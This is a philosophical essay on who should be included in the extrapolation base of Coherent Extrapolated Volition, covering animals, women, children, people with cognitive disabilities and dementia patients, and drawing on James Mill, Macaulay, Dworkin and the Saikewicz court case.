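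The Arbital entry on CEV considers a proposal to put all mammals in the base, and argues that our own extrapolated volitions can decide the matter. If we really ought to care about mammals, and even to extrapolate their volitions, then nearly all of us would come to think so after enough reflection, and our extrapolated volitions would choose it. If our extrapolated volitions would not choose it, then including mammals wasn't right, and builders who put them in from the start would have made permanent the kind of mistake that extrapolation is meant to catch.

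One point in favour of this argument is that wrongly excluding other mammals looks easier to undo than wrongly including them. A base of only humans can admit other mammals later, but a base that included them would probably never expel them, because they would have a say in the decision and would greatly outnumber us.

But the argument doesn't show that what people's combined volitions would choose is right. On Yudkowsky's own theory of ethics, what a person means by "right" is roughly what her own extrapolated volition would want. Suppose a woman's volition would favour including mammals however long she reflected, but most other people's volitions would not. The AI would then leave mammals out, but this wouldn't show that she was wrong, even on Yudkowsky's theory. The entry accepts this point in the "selfish bastards" case, where the horrified minority who built the AI would have no reason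 to trust the combined volition over their own judgment.

Moret objects to the argument for a different reason. He thinks that because the builders have to choose the base while they are still uncertain, they should include any being with a real chance of being sentient. But each new member reduces the influence of the others, and a member with strange enough wishes might harm them. Moret therefore also has to show that wrongly including a being is a less serious mistake than wrongly leaving it out.

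### James Mill and the interests of women

In 1820 James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, published an essay on government that relied on indirect inclusion. He held that people with unchecked power will use it to take whatever they want from everyone else. Kings and aristocracies would therefore rule badly, and the community had to protect itself by electing representatives. But he did not think everyone needed a vote. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*, he wrote that people whose interests are "indisputably included" in those of others "may be struck off without inconvenience". He thought children's interests were included in those of their parents, and women's in those of their fathers or husbands.

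The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay answered Mill in March 1829, in a review reprinted in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. He complained that Mill "placidly dogmatises away the interest of one half of the human race" without offering a single fact. Mill claimed to be writing for mankind, not just England, and Macaulay said that in most of the world men kept women in something close to slavery. He asked whether an Italian father had the same interest as the daughter he put in a convent.

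Macaulay granted that a respectable Englishman might have the same interest as his wife, but asked why. A husband who loves his wife enjoys seeing her pleased, and even one who dislikes her doesn't want the whole neighbourhood to condemn him for being mean to her. Mill could not appeal to either motive, because his case against kings assumed that such motives are too weak to restrain anybody with power. If the kindness of men is enough to protect women, the kindness of a king might be enough to protect his subjects. Macaulay found a real inconsistency, although he was attacking Mill's method of deducing politics from a few assumptions about human nature, not campaigning for votes for women.

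Of Macaulay's two motives, affection would presumably survive CEV's idealisation, and might grow as people learned more about those they had ignored. Shame is more doubtful, because it works on the husband through his having to go on living among neighbours who can see how he treats his wife. Something like the neighbours' opinion might remain in CEV's model, but a wife outside the base would have no part in forming it.

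Affection also has a limit that Macaulay didn't discuss, which is that people act on their own ideas of what is good for those they love. A man in 1820 might have adored his daughter and used his vote to keep universities closed to her, because he thought study would make her ill. Better information would correct that belief, but it might not change a settled conviction about how women ought to live. Someone included only indirectly gets what other people want for her, which may differ from what she wants. The difference matters a great deal for a grown woman or a ten-year-old, and less for a hen, who has no volition about most questions.

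Later events give some support to both sides. In 1918 an all-male House of Commons gave the vote to many British women over 30. Those in power chose to share it, much as one would expect from the Arbital argument, and they did so without any idealisation. But this was 98 years after Mill's essay, and women had campaigned for it for decades. CEV is supposed to remove the delay, because the AI would work out at once what people would think after long reflection. But it has no substitute for the campaign, and many of the beings it leaves out could never campaign for themselves.

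### A base of men, or of one chief executive

Moret asks readers to imagine two other versions of CEV, one that extrapolates only men's volitions and one that extrapolates only those of the chief executive of the company that first builds a superintelligent AI. The defence of a human-only base would work just as well for either version. If it is right to include the people left out, the men or the chief executive would choose to include them once their volitions were extrapolated.

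Moret accepts that men who had thought for long enough under ideal conditions might care about women's interests as much as their own. He still thinks we would reject both schemes, because the chance that those included would not care this much about the others is too large, and we could avoid that risk by including everyone. He argues that a human-only base creates the same kind of risk for every other sentient being. Moret's chief executive is in much the same position as Macaulay's king, except that an AI has first improved the executive's mind.

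The Arbital entry largely concedes the comparison. The first of its three replies to people who want mammals in the base is that we could be wrong about mammals, and our volitions can decide whether to include them. The second is that we might care about mammals' welfare and still regret including their extrapolated wishes, which could be very weird. The entry admits that these two replies alone would equally justify a base of only the people who contributed to the project. The contributors could be wrong to include everyone else, and could let their own volitions decide. They could also care about other people's welfare while fearing "some spectacular horror" in those people's volitions.

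With humans, the contributors' veto is meant to deal with this fear. The entry then asks why the builders shouldn't also extrapolate animals, let the contributors check the outcome, and fall back on humans alone if it is horrible. It answers that mammals aren't sponsoring the project or allowing it to go ahead, and won't get angry with people who ignore them. This answer has nothing to do with whether mammals matter. The first two replies therefore can't justify including only humans, and the case for doing so depends entirely on the third, which is about fairness between people who disagree.

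An AI would learn far more from a woman's volition than from a hen's, so leaving women out would lose more. A defender of the human-only base could point this out, but Moret thinks that comparing the exclusion of animals to the exclusion of women understates the danger to animals. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and women are much closer and more similar to men than animals are to humans. He also asks us to imagine a world where men already treated women as factory farms treat animals, making them suffer throughout their lives and killing almost all of them before adulthood. In that world we would trust a men-only base much less.

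How much factory farming should worry us depends on why people put up with it. More knowledge and reflection could change their wishes a great deal if they don't know or don't think about what happens on farms, but may change very little if they know and don't mind. Brian Tomasik, in *CEV*, is pessimistic, and expects some people would want to spread life through the universe however much suffering came with it. One of his readers replied that the public that buys factory-farmed meat also supports laws against cruelty to animals, which suggests that people care more than their shopping implies. Tomasik answered that there were hundreds of organisations for preserving nature and basically none for reducing wild animals' suffering. Neither observation tells us much about what people would want after years of reflection, but they make it hard to be confident that the hen's interests are safe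 with us.

Moret also argues that people who think it important to exclude animals from the base must expect that including them would change the result. If our volitions would protect animals just as well either way, including them would hardly matter. These people may still be right to exclude animals, if the change would be for the worse, but they can't also claim that animals lose nothing by being excluded.

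### Spending one's own share

The Arbital entry's third reply considers two people who disagree. One wants the AI to protect animals from the outset, and the other, Alice, doesn't care about them. The programmers have no particular reason to listen to one over the other. If they give each an equal share of influence, the first can use hers to protect animals and Alice can use hers on something else. The entry says that the argument then shifts from whether animals will be protected if a minority strongly wants it to whether that minority should have to spend some of its influence on protecting them. The entry's position is that it should.

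Suppose a base has 100 members with equal influence, and 10 of them use half their influence on behalf of an outside group. The group then gets 5 members' worth of influence, or 5% of the total. If 25 people from the group joined the base instead, they would hold 25/125 of the influence, or 20%. To get 20% indirectly, the group would need 40 of the original 100 members to use half their influence on its behalf.

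The two arrangements also divide the burden differently. With indirect inclusion, each of the ten friends gives up half of her influence over everything else, and the other 90 members give up nothing. With direct inclusion, every original member's share falls equally, from 1% of the total to 0.8%. The ten friends can then use their whole share for their own lives, as the others do, or keep helping as before, which gives the group 24%.

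Whether it is fair to leave the burden to the friends depends on what they want. If the ten wanted more cathedrals, nobody would think the other 90 should have to contribute. But if a man kept a child locked in his cellar, we wouldn't expect the neighbours who objected to buy her freedom with their own savings, because she has a claim to it whether or not anyone else cares. Programmers who leave animals out to avoid deciding which of these cases they resemble are still taking a side, since the hen's claim then counts only as one of her friends' tastes. As Tomasik puts it, wherever you draw the line around the minds that count, "you're already inserting your values into the process".

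Tomasik later became more sympathetic to CEV as a compromise, reasoning that cooperation means giving up some of what you want to avoid getting nothing. This is a good reason for the vegan to accept a deal with Alice, but it doesn't show that the deal is fair to the hen, who isn't a party to it.

### When is 5% enough?

A small share can be enough if nobody else cares much about the question. According to the Arbital entry, animals would likely be safe under the parliamentary model because most people would probably gain little from hurting them once a superintelligence could meet human needs in other ways. A few strong opponents should then be able to prevent it.

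In the example, the ten friends bring 5 members' worth of influence to the question. If each of the other 90 members would spend 1% of a share on opposing them, the opposition totals 0.9 and the friends win easily. If each would spend 10%, it totals 9 and the friends lose. The two sides are equal when each opponent spends 5/90 of a share, or about 5.6%. If the group had 25 members of its own who spent everything on the question, the other 90 would each have to spend about 28% to beat them, even if the friends didn't help. Indirect inclusion is also easy to cancel, since five members who hated the group and spent everything against it would offset all of the friends' influence.

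So 5% is probably enough to stop cruelty that people commit only because it is slightly cheaper or more convenient. It is probably not enough when the suffering comes from something many people value highly, such as wild nature in Tomasik's example, and it would certainly fail in the "selfish bastards" case. Removing uncaring volitions from the base, as the entry's fallback would do, might not help animals much, since a person can care deeply about all humans and nothing else.

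These sums also hold only if a share of influence always brings some benefit. If the AI divided up land, 5% might make an excellent reserve for the hens living on it, but it would do nothing for hens on the other 95%. Protection from harm has to apply everywhere, so a right to block certain things may be more valuable to an outside group than a share of the total.

Where people's volitions differ, CEV, at least as Yudkowsky has described it, would have the AI keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them, so it isn't a system of shares. Ten people's strong objection to cruelty might still be enough to prevent it, since CEV needs less agreement to rule something out than to require it. But their wish for the AI to treat sick wild birds might achieve nothing if most people were indifferent. A group that needs active help is therefore worse placed than one that only needs others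 to leave it alone.

### A boundary that living people can accept

The remaining argument for a human-only base is that people need to agree on one. The Arbital entry compares choosing a base to a dispute between two physicists over the mass of the electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure, but both might accept one that works out the answer from evidence. Similarly, Alice has no good argument to persuade Carol and Dennis that an AI should follow her extrapolated volition rather than Bob's. A base that includes everyone is the obvious Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out to all of them.

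The entry defines "everyone" as everyone still alive, since that simple boundary includes all the people who now have a part in politics. It leaves out the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964. The AI can include him later if a supermajority of extrapolated volitions would favor it. The entry adds that Szilard, being dead, can't rebuke the builders if they leave him out.

Newborn babies and uncontacted tribes won't rebuke anybody either. The entry's reasons for including them are that they have a stake in the future, their relatives would mind if they were left out, ignoring powerless people seems nastier when they are alive than when they are dead, and including them keeps the boundary simple. Most of these reasons also apply to a family dog, who is alive and powerless, may well live in that future, and has owners who would mind. Only the simplicity of the boundary clearly distinguishes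 the baby from the dog.

Moret replies that simplicity doesn't make a base morally better, since extrapolating a single person would be simpler still. This partly misses the point, because the entry's aim is a boundary that is both simple and acceptable to people, and almost nobody would accept a base of one. His stronger argument is that decision-makers of earlier times would have excluded many powerless humans without feeling they had been unfair. In 1820, for example, "all grown men" would have been a simple boundary, and James Mill's readers might have considered it generous.

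Avoiding conflict also probably does not lead to equal shares for all living people. The reader who commented on the Arbital entry points out that the natural way to avoid a fight is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are the people best able to wreck an agreement. Another of Tomasik's readers gives a better practical reason for including all humans. If a project can leave out the people whose values it dislikes, everyone has a motive to finish first, and careful work gives way to a race. This is a good argument for including anyone who could join such a race, or whose family or country could, so it applies to almost every baby but very few hens.

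The need for agreement may still be reason enough to start with humans. Moret concedes that if some of those in charge strongly preferred a human-only base, pressing for a wider one could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. But that is a reason to give way to people who would otherwise cause trouble, and it would have applied equally to a project in 1820 whose backers refused to include women.

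## What follows for children?

One defence of the voting age, that everybody has to wait their turn, might still justify leaving children out of an extrapolation base. *Is child disenfranchisement justified?* describes children as one of the few groups that almost every state excludes. This helps the argument because almost nobody escapes the wait by being born somewhere else. Beckman notes that the average voting age has fallen in every decade since universal suffrage began, so older generations waited longer. But a few years' difference is small compared with the sixty or so years of voting that follow.

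### One round or many

The argument that children's exclusion is only temporary works for elections because they are held repeatedly. If a country votes every five years, someone who gets the vote at 18 and dies at 80 will have about twelve chances to use it. Suppose instead that a country held a single election, gave the winners unlimited power and never voted again. A girl who was 17 on polling day would be excluded permanently, even though her 18-year-old brother could vote.

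CEV looks rather like that single election. Yudkowsky calls it an initial dynamic, meaning a process the AI starts with. The AI works out what humanity wants, which may be a different AI, a constitution, or no such system at all. He first planned for influence to depend on how much people's volitions agreed, with something like political compromise where they didn't. While writing the essay, he changed his mind and suggested that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure at once, because otherwise humanity could get stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

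Yudkowsky guesses that whatever replaces CEV will contain a bill of rights, and that it might bind every later system even if people change their minds. That would make the first round much more important, because children left out of that round would have had no part in writing the bill, however good it might be.

Other parts of the essay suggest that she might get a turn later. Yudkowsky imagines people living under CEV for a while, as a "breathing space to grow up", and he mentions a next round in which humanity could admit new members. Whether a later turn would give her an equal say depends on how much the earlier rounds leave undecided.

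Suppose the AI extrapolates the volitions of all living adults in 2040 and again every twenty years, and that everyone lives to 85. A man who is 40 in 2040 takes part in that round and in those of 2060 and 2080. A girl who is 17 in 2040 also takes part in three rounds, in 2060, 2080 and 2100. If every round can undo the previous one, as a new parliament can repeal old laws, she has little reason to complain. But suppose each round permanently settles 90% of whatever is still open. The man then has a say in 90 + 9 + 0.9, or 99.9%, of all that will ever be decided, and the girl has a say in 9 + 0.9 + 0.09, or 9.99%, which is a tenth of his share.

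Repeated extrapolation therefore restores the argument only if later rounds can reverse earlier ones and no round can cancel the next. It also doesn't help a child who dies before her turn. A powerful AI might help by lengthening lives, since ageing is one of the rules of nature that Yudkowsky would like to change. A wait of twenty years would matter little to someone who expected to live for a thousand. But the adults in the first round would decide whether to lengthen anyone's life.

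### A base of adults only

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an age limit for the base, the group whose volitions the AI extrapolates. He asks whether it should contain embryos, patients with severe dementia, the dead and several other groups, then offers the option of starting with all adults alive when the AI is created. Their combined volition could decide whether to admit anyone else. He adds that the number of "marginals" at the edge of this base is "relatively small", so the result may not depend much on exactly where the line falls.

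That is reasonable for patients in a permanent vegetative state, but there are a great many children. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) uses United Nations estimates for 2024, when 2,413 million of the world's 8,162 million people, or about 30%, were under 18. Liu gives a figure of 2,355 million for 2015, so the number was much the same when Bostrom's book came out. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 2024* (2024) gives a slightly lower current figure of about 2.3 billion and expects roughly the same number in the 2050s, so the problem would remain even if the AI were built then. Even a base of everyone aged five or over would leave out 647 million people, or 8% of humanity.

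Bostrom may not have been thinking of children. He doesn't include them in his list of "marginal persons", and his example of a borderline case is a fetus. If he meant only the groups on that list, his remark about numbers is more plausible, but it doesn't cover children, the largest group that a base of adults would exclude.

Adding children to the base, even in large numbers, would make no difference if their extrapolated volitions varied in the same way as adults' do. But suppose the AI acts only on proposals that 80% of the base supports, and that 85% of adults and 60% of children would support a certain proposal. The proposal would pass with only adults in the base. With children included, support would be 0.704 × 85% + 0.296 × 60%, or about 78%, and it would fail. CEV has no fixed threshold like this, but it does depend on how widely people agree.

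An age limit would also shift influence from countries with younger populations to those with older ones. Two countries of 100 million people each have equal weight if everyone counts. If only adults count, a country where half the people are under 18 has 50 million members in the base, while one where 15% are under 18 has 85 million. African countries, which have the youngest populations, would probably lose the most.

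Leaving out everyone under 18 would increase each adult's share of influence by about 42%. Bostrom warns that a selfish group might try to get a larger share of the future by keeping others out of the extrapolation base. He also warns that if the AI acted only on broad agreement, a minority could block protection for outsiders, by which he means animals and digital minds. Children are much safer, because most adults love at least one of them, but their admission would still depend on adults, whose share it would reduce.

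The AI also would not need to use age as a proxy for competence. If it had modelled more than five billion adults, it could model a 17-year-old too, and that model would provide far more information about her mind than her age does.

### Why include someone who can't vote?

The Arbital entry includes children from the start, along with others who can't currently "vote for or against anything", such as frozen people whom doctors might one day revive. Only two of Yudkowsky's four reasons for this are about the child.

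The argument that ignoring powerless living people is nastier than ignoring the dead applies to children only if they have wishes to ignore. It therefore gives a six-year-old a stronger claim to be included than a newborn, whose volition covers very little.

Young people have the largest stake in the future that the AI shapes, and having a stake gives even newborns a claim to influence it. A six-year-old might live in that future for 75 years, and her great-grandmother for five. If influence depended on the size of a person's stake, the girl would get much more than her great-grandmother. The entry proposes equal weight, which is easier to agree on. Old people can also care a great deal about what happens after they die.

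Relatives might take offence if an AI left a child out, but it isn't clear that they want the child's own wishes to count. A father might be furious if an AI neglected his daughter, and just as furious to learn that it had consulted an idealised version of her who disagreed with him. He might be happier if the AI gave him her share.

The remaining reason for including children is simplicity. "Every living person" is simpler than "every living adult", which requires somebody to choose an age. But this reason has nothing to do with what children want or need, and the boundary is less simple at the start of life, where people disagree about whether a fetus counts. Birth would be a clear line, though if the AI began its work between the births of twins, only the first-born would be in the base.

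Even if the relatives didn't mind and somebody found an equally simple boundary that left children out, a child's own wishes and the life she is going to lead seem reason enough to include her.

### Which version of a six-year-old?

Suppose Nora is six and lives in a strict religious village. She hates school, wants her best friend to live next door forever, and intends to be a vet. To extrapolate her volition, the AI must choose which version of Nora to start from, such as the six-year-old or the adult she would become.

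The extrapolation could start from Nora as she is, adding facts, time to think and self-control, but not adolescence. This is less likely to produce a super-infant than starting from a baby, since Nora often talks about what she will do when she grows up. CEV extrapolates people partly towards who they wish to be, so her wishes might lead the model towards adulthood, even if she mostly pictures adulthood as having a dog and going to bed late. Her upbringing strongly influences this version of her, because nearly everything she believes about the world outside the village came from her parents.

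The AI could instead predict the adult Nora will most likely become and extrapolate that woman's volition. By then teachers, friends and books will have weakened her parents' influence. But the prediction would also include the effects of unfair circumstances. If girls in the village leave school at 12, the most likely adult Nora left school at 12 and may have come to think that this is right. More knowledge might change her mind, but the AI would still be starting from a woman shaped by that unfairness.

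This prediction is also circular. How Nora grows up depends on what the AI does to the world, which depends on what Nora and everybody else turn out to want. In 2004 Yudkowsky said he was still working on how to order the steps so that the calculation didn't loop forever. The AI could predict how Nora would have grown up if nobody had built it, but that prediction would describe her life in a world that no longer existed.

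A third possibility is to use several adult Noras and weight them by likelihood. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Nora will grow up to support the village's ban on Sunday work and a 40% chance that she will oppose it. If the AI started only from the most likely adult, it would count her as a supporter. It would also count a million children in the same position as a million supporters, even though 400,000 of them would grow up to be opponents. Weighting the possible adults gives a much more accurate count of 600,000 supporters and 400,000 opponents. It is also closer to what Yudkowsky describes, because he wants the AI to calculate a range of possibilities for each person, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

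Under this method, children would have less influence than adults on anything they might change their minds about. Nora's possible selves mostly cancel out on Sunday work, leaving a net contribution of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 of a vote. An adult whose model is 95% certain to support the ban contributes 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. The difference seems fair, because Nora hasn't made up her mind yet. Nearly all her possible selves agree on whether the village should have clean water, so she counts for as much as anyone on that question.

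It seems less fair that Nora's father could increase her influence by isolating her. If he taught her at home and kept her away from outsiders, he might raise the chance that she will support the ban from 60% to 90%. Her net contribution would rise from 0.2 to 0.8, so the children of very strict parents could count four times as much as those whose parents let them decide. The AI could ignore her actual upbringing and average over all the homes she might have grown up in. But most of those versions of Nora would speak other languages and love other people, and it is hard to see in what sense they would be her.

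CEV has a partial remedy, because Nora's model would grow up among idealised models of her parents. If her father would regret his harshness after thinking about it, his model might be gentler. Yudkowsky would also let CEV leave out social influences that people judge not worth extrapolating, such as trashy television. Nora's simulated childhood could therefore be much better than her real one. The woman it produced might be wiser, but she would have less in common with the girl whose wishes she was supposed to express.

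Researchers could test an AI's forecasts of how children will ordinarily grow up, unlike its forecasts of fifty years of idealised growth. They could have the AI model a thousand six-year-olds, wait twelve years, and check whether outcomes it rated 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. Existing studies that have followed people since birth might provide an answer sooner, if they recorded enough about the children at six. Good results would show that the AI could predict how children grow up, but not that it could predict what they would want after learning everything the AI knows.

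All the adult versions also leave out the child who exists now. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school among the normal practices that later generations might conceivably regard as we regard slavery, though he doesn't argue that they will. If the AI asked only adult Noras about school, it would be asking people who no longer had to go, who might be glad they went and might have forgotten how long an afternoon felt. Beckman's complaint that society ignores what children want as children would also apply to this AI. Adults may also undervalue some good things about childhood, such as being completely absorbed in a game, because they can no longer enjoy them in the same way.

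It therefore seems best to use different versions of Nora for different questions. Her present mind is the better guide to how much of her day she should spend playing, or which parent she should live with if they separate. The weighted adults she could become are a better guide to whether humans should settle other planets. Those adults should probably overrule her on vaccination, because she dislikes needles but they would have to live with the effects if she caught polio. School is the hardest case, because it takes up much of her childhood and affects nearly everything after it.

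### Growing up first

Yudkowsky's suggestion that a six-year-old might first have to become an 18-year-old could apply to the AI's model of the child or to the real child. If the AI applied this rule only inside its model, it would start from an 18-year-old Nora, but it could just as easily continue to 40. Studies of when adolescents' reasoning and self-restraint mature may help a country choose a voting age, but they give no reason to stop a simulation at that age. If the AI added fifty years to everyone, Nora would be 56 and a professor who is now 60 would be 110. Both would be well past any voting age, though the AI would have to guess more of Nora's life.

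The rule would work very differently for the real Nora. In the future Yudkowsky was considering, people could redesign their own minds, and Nora would have to wait twelve years to redesign hers. The argument from temporary exclusion succeeds here, because every child would get the same power over her own mind at the same age, and nobody could use it up before her turn came. Yudkowsky leaves open whether an adult could later choose to return to the mind of a six-year-old. But the rule only concerns what Nora may do to herself, so it doesn't compensate her for having no part in a decision about everybody's future.

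### Parents with extra votes

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents vote on behalf of their children, an idea now called Demeny voting. Kleinfeld and Sachs's proposal is a recent version, part of what Stephanopoulos calls a sizable literature on giving children votes directly or by proxy.

Demeny voting resembles modelling Nora in several ways. Both count her without requiring her to do anything, so her competence doesn't matter. Both give more influence to places with many children. In both, someone else decides what to enter on her behalf, and she can do very little if they get it wrong.

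But a proxy vote depends on who is looking after the child. Kleinfeld and Sachs have to deal with children who have no parents or live in orphanages or foster care, parents who aren't eligible to vote, parents without custody, minors whom the law already treats as independent, and problems about where people live. An AI that modelled Nora's own mind would avoid most of these difficulties, and it could count an orphan the same way it counts her.

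A model of Nora could also predict that she would disagree with her parents. Suppose two parents with two children support the same party, so that with Demeny voting they give it four votes. If the AI modelled the children instead, and each had an 80% chance of agreeing with the parents, on average 1.6 of them would support the party and 0.4 would oppose it. The family would add 3.2 to the party's lead instead of 4. If each child had a 50% chance of agreeing, the family would add only 2, the same as a couple with no children. Parents who vote on Nora's behalf exactly as they vote themselves in effect assume that she would always agree with them.

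Conscientious parents might not do that. A father who dislikes paying taxes might still cast Nora's vote for a party that would spend more on her school. He has known her for six years and has seen her come home in tears. An AI that started from an adult Nora might pay less attention to this than he does.

Demeny voting also makes mistakes easier to correct. If Nora's father votes for a party that makes her school worse, he can vote against it next time, and when she turns 18 the vote becomes hers. If an AI misjudges her in a single extrapolation, she may have to live with the mistake permanently. In a scheme with several rounds, the AI could start each new round from the person Nora has become, so a wrong guess it made when she was six would no longer count when she was 26.

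## What follows for people with cognitive disabilities?

An AI can base a six-year-old's extrapolated volition partly on the adults she might become. That doesn't help with most cognitive disabilities, because people don't grow out of them. People with cognitive disabilities also differ widely in how much an AI would have to extrapolate from. A woman with a mild intellectual disability may have firm opinions about her job and her government. A retired judge with Alzheimer's disease held such opinions for fifty years and has lost many of them. A man with a profound disability from birth may never have used a word.

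Courts disagree about whether a state may deny the vote to any people with cognitive disabilities, but a person doesn't have to do anything to be included in an extrapolation base, so these disabilities are no obvious reason to leave anyone out. It is much less clear which version of each person the AI should start from, and how far it may change the person's mind before determining what they want.

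### People who can say what they want

Ruth is 34 and has a mild intellectual disability. She works in a garden centre, reads slowly, and wants to move into a flat with her boyfriend. An AI could extrapolate her volition about the flat much as it would for a professor who wanted to move house. It could model what she would want if she knew more about rents and had time to think, then explain the result to her, and she could say whether it was right.

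Ruth might still fail a legal test of capacity for a more complicated decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* argues that such a person can have values to base a decision on even if she can't make it alone. For example, a patient who can't follow the consequences of two treatments may love dancing, and only one of the treatments would let her continue. Somebody who knows this can work out which treatment suits her. Extrapolation is meant to do the same, and it should serve her better than a rule about what a reasonable patient would want.

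One part of CEV could put Ruth at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky would give less power, especially power to make something happen, to volitions that are more distant, meaning harder to explain to the person. Suppose that Ruth's model and a lawyer's model both favour the same reform of housing law. The lawyer would understand the reform in five minutes, while Ruth might need a week. On a literal reading, the same wish is more distant for Ruth and counts for less, so CEV would include her but give her less influence because of her competence.

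The AI could avoid this by measuring how hard the reform is to explain to Ruth with proper help, such as pictures, a patient friend and as much time as she needs. Disability law has moved in this direction. UN News (2014) reports that the United Nations committee on disability rights wants states to provide a broad range of support for people making legally binding decisions, instead of letting others decide for them.

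Philosophers disagree about what a supporter should be. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compare a supporter to a prosthetic leg, because the supporter does some of the person's thinking without replacing her ideas, just as the leg does some of her walking. McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, prefer to think of support as a collaboration. An AI that modelled Ruth without talking to her would fit neither account, since she would not be using it or working with it. Ruth can talk, so it would make sense to ask her about the model's conclusions, at least those that affect her own life. Asking her would also help catch the bias towards typical people that researchers have found in digital twins.

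### Margo before and after dementia

*Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) retells a case from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. A medical student named Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, who had advanced dementia, and called her "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed an advance directive refusing everything but palliative care if she developed dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

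Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in seeing the things one cares about become real. A sailor who loved his wooden boat had a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. Margo's wish not to live on with dementia is also a critical interest, and she formed it while she could still run her own life. Dworkin thinks it remains one of her most important interests even though she no longer understands it. An AI that followed Dworkin would start its extrapolation from Margo's mind as it was before the disease.

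The boat example makes his view look more attractive than it is, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following the directive would deprive Margo of the rest of a happy life.

In *Advance Care Planning*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives practical reasons for limiting such directives. People face barriers to making an informed choice in advance, they are poor at predicting how good life with dementia will be, and the directive may harm the person who now has dementia. In a 1986 article, she also argued that carers should decide for the patient as they are now, because a decision can affect only the patient's present and future. She added that such a drastic psychological change might even leave a different individual, over whom the earlier one has no authority. Her arguments imply that the AI should start from Margo's mind as it is today.

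Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and is a party to this dispute, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She points out that running one's own life takes two abilities, valuing things and acting on those values in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second and leave the first. A patient may care deeply about her family but be too confused to act on it. Jaworska thinks that such a patient's present wishes keep their authority as long as she still values something, and that a surrogate should help her act on them. On this view, an AI extrapolating Margo's volition should again start from her present mind, provided that she has values as well as pleasures.

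Jaworska argues that even if Margo has only pleasures left, her interest in staying alive can outweigh the earlier Margo's interest in how her life story ends, because a few years of dementia can do only so much damage to an otherwise successful life. Jeff McMahan instead gives priority to the earlier person, who was rational and lived the longer and more substantial part of the life, and he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in living on.

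Jaworska's view fits extrapolation well, because an AI could supply the memory and planning that the patient has lost. But it is hard to know how much the AI should restore. Giving its model of Margo all her old memories and cognitive abilities might simply recreate the woman who signed the directive, while restoring the abilities without the memories might create a clever stranger. It would be more cautious to tell the model what Margo used to believe without making it believe those things again. Someone who has left the church, for example, still knows what they used to think about sin and can consider whether any of it still persuades them.

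Even starting from the earlier Margo, CEV would not treat her directive as final, because it is based on what she would have wanted if she had known more, including how happy she was going to be. If she signed because she expected to be miserable, her extrapolated volition might be to take the antibiotics. Starting from the earlier Margo, as Dworkin would, and starting from the present Margo, as Dresser would, would then lead to the same treatment. The treatments would still differ if the earlier Margo considered dementia degrading however pleasant it was.

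The dispute also affects whether the base includes the earlier Margo. If Dresser is right that dementia can result in a different individual, the earlier Margo no longer exists, and a base of living people would include only her successor. If Dworkin is right, Margo has been the same person throughout, and her old convictions are still hers.

For most of what CEV would decide, an AI could use both minds without resolving this question. The present Margo is the better guide to her meals, her music and, I think, whether to treat her pneumonia, since she is the one who will live or die. The earlier Margo had opinions about how humanity should govern itself or settle other planets, so she is the better guide on those matters. Following those opinions doesn't override the woman in the nursing home, who has none.

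### What would Joseph Saikewicz have chosen?

In April 1976 doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz had an incurable form of leukaemia. He was 67, had an IQ of 10, and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. He communicated through gestures and grunts. His only known relatives, two sisters, preferred not to be involved. Chemotherapy offered a 30–40% chance of remission, which would probably last 2 to 13 months. It would also make him very ill, and staff might have to restrain him to give it. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain.

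A probate judge ordered that Saikewicz should not have chemotherapy, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the order. He died in September 1976. The court gave its reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). It held that because a competent patient may refuse treatment that would only prolong dying, an incompetent patient must have the same right, or the law would treat him as worth less than other people. Somebody else therefore had to exercise the right for him.

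The court used substituted judgement, so it had to work out what Saikewicz would have chosen. Most people with his disease chose chemotherapy, but the judges thought this was very weak evidence of what he would choose. Other patients know why they are in pain, and hope helps them bear it. For a fair comparison, one would have to ask people whether they would agree to something painful in a strange place, perhaps under restraint, for reasons they could never understand.

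The judges wanted the decision Saikewicz would have made if he had been competent, but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". In effect, they imagined a competent Saikewicz choosing on behalf of the real one, who would be frightened by the needles and would never know what they were for. This closely resembles ideal-adviser theories of well-being.

Critics say that this is really a best-interests decision, based on what would be good for Saikewicz and not on what he would choose. Much in the record supports them. The guardian appointed for the case had recommended against treatment as being "in his best interests". The probate judge then weighed two considerations in favour of chemotherapy against six opposed to it, including his age, the side effects and the low chance of remission. The higher court went through the same list and presented the result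 as what Saikewicz would have chosen, though nobody had found any opinion of his about illness or death. The court admitted that for a man who had never been competent it might have to rely more on objective criteria. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Medical Treatment Decisions for Children in DCF Custody*, the same court soon held that for a child the two tests are "essentially coextensive".

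Saikewicz had also never been competent. Lawyers usually reserve substituted judgement for people who once were, because it is meant to respect their former autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that a surrogate can reconstruct the point of view of someone who has never been competent but has a rich inner life. It considers the idea incoherent for people who lack even the starting points of a decision.

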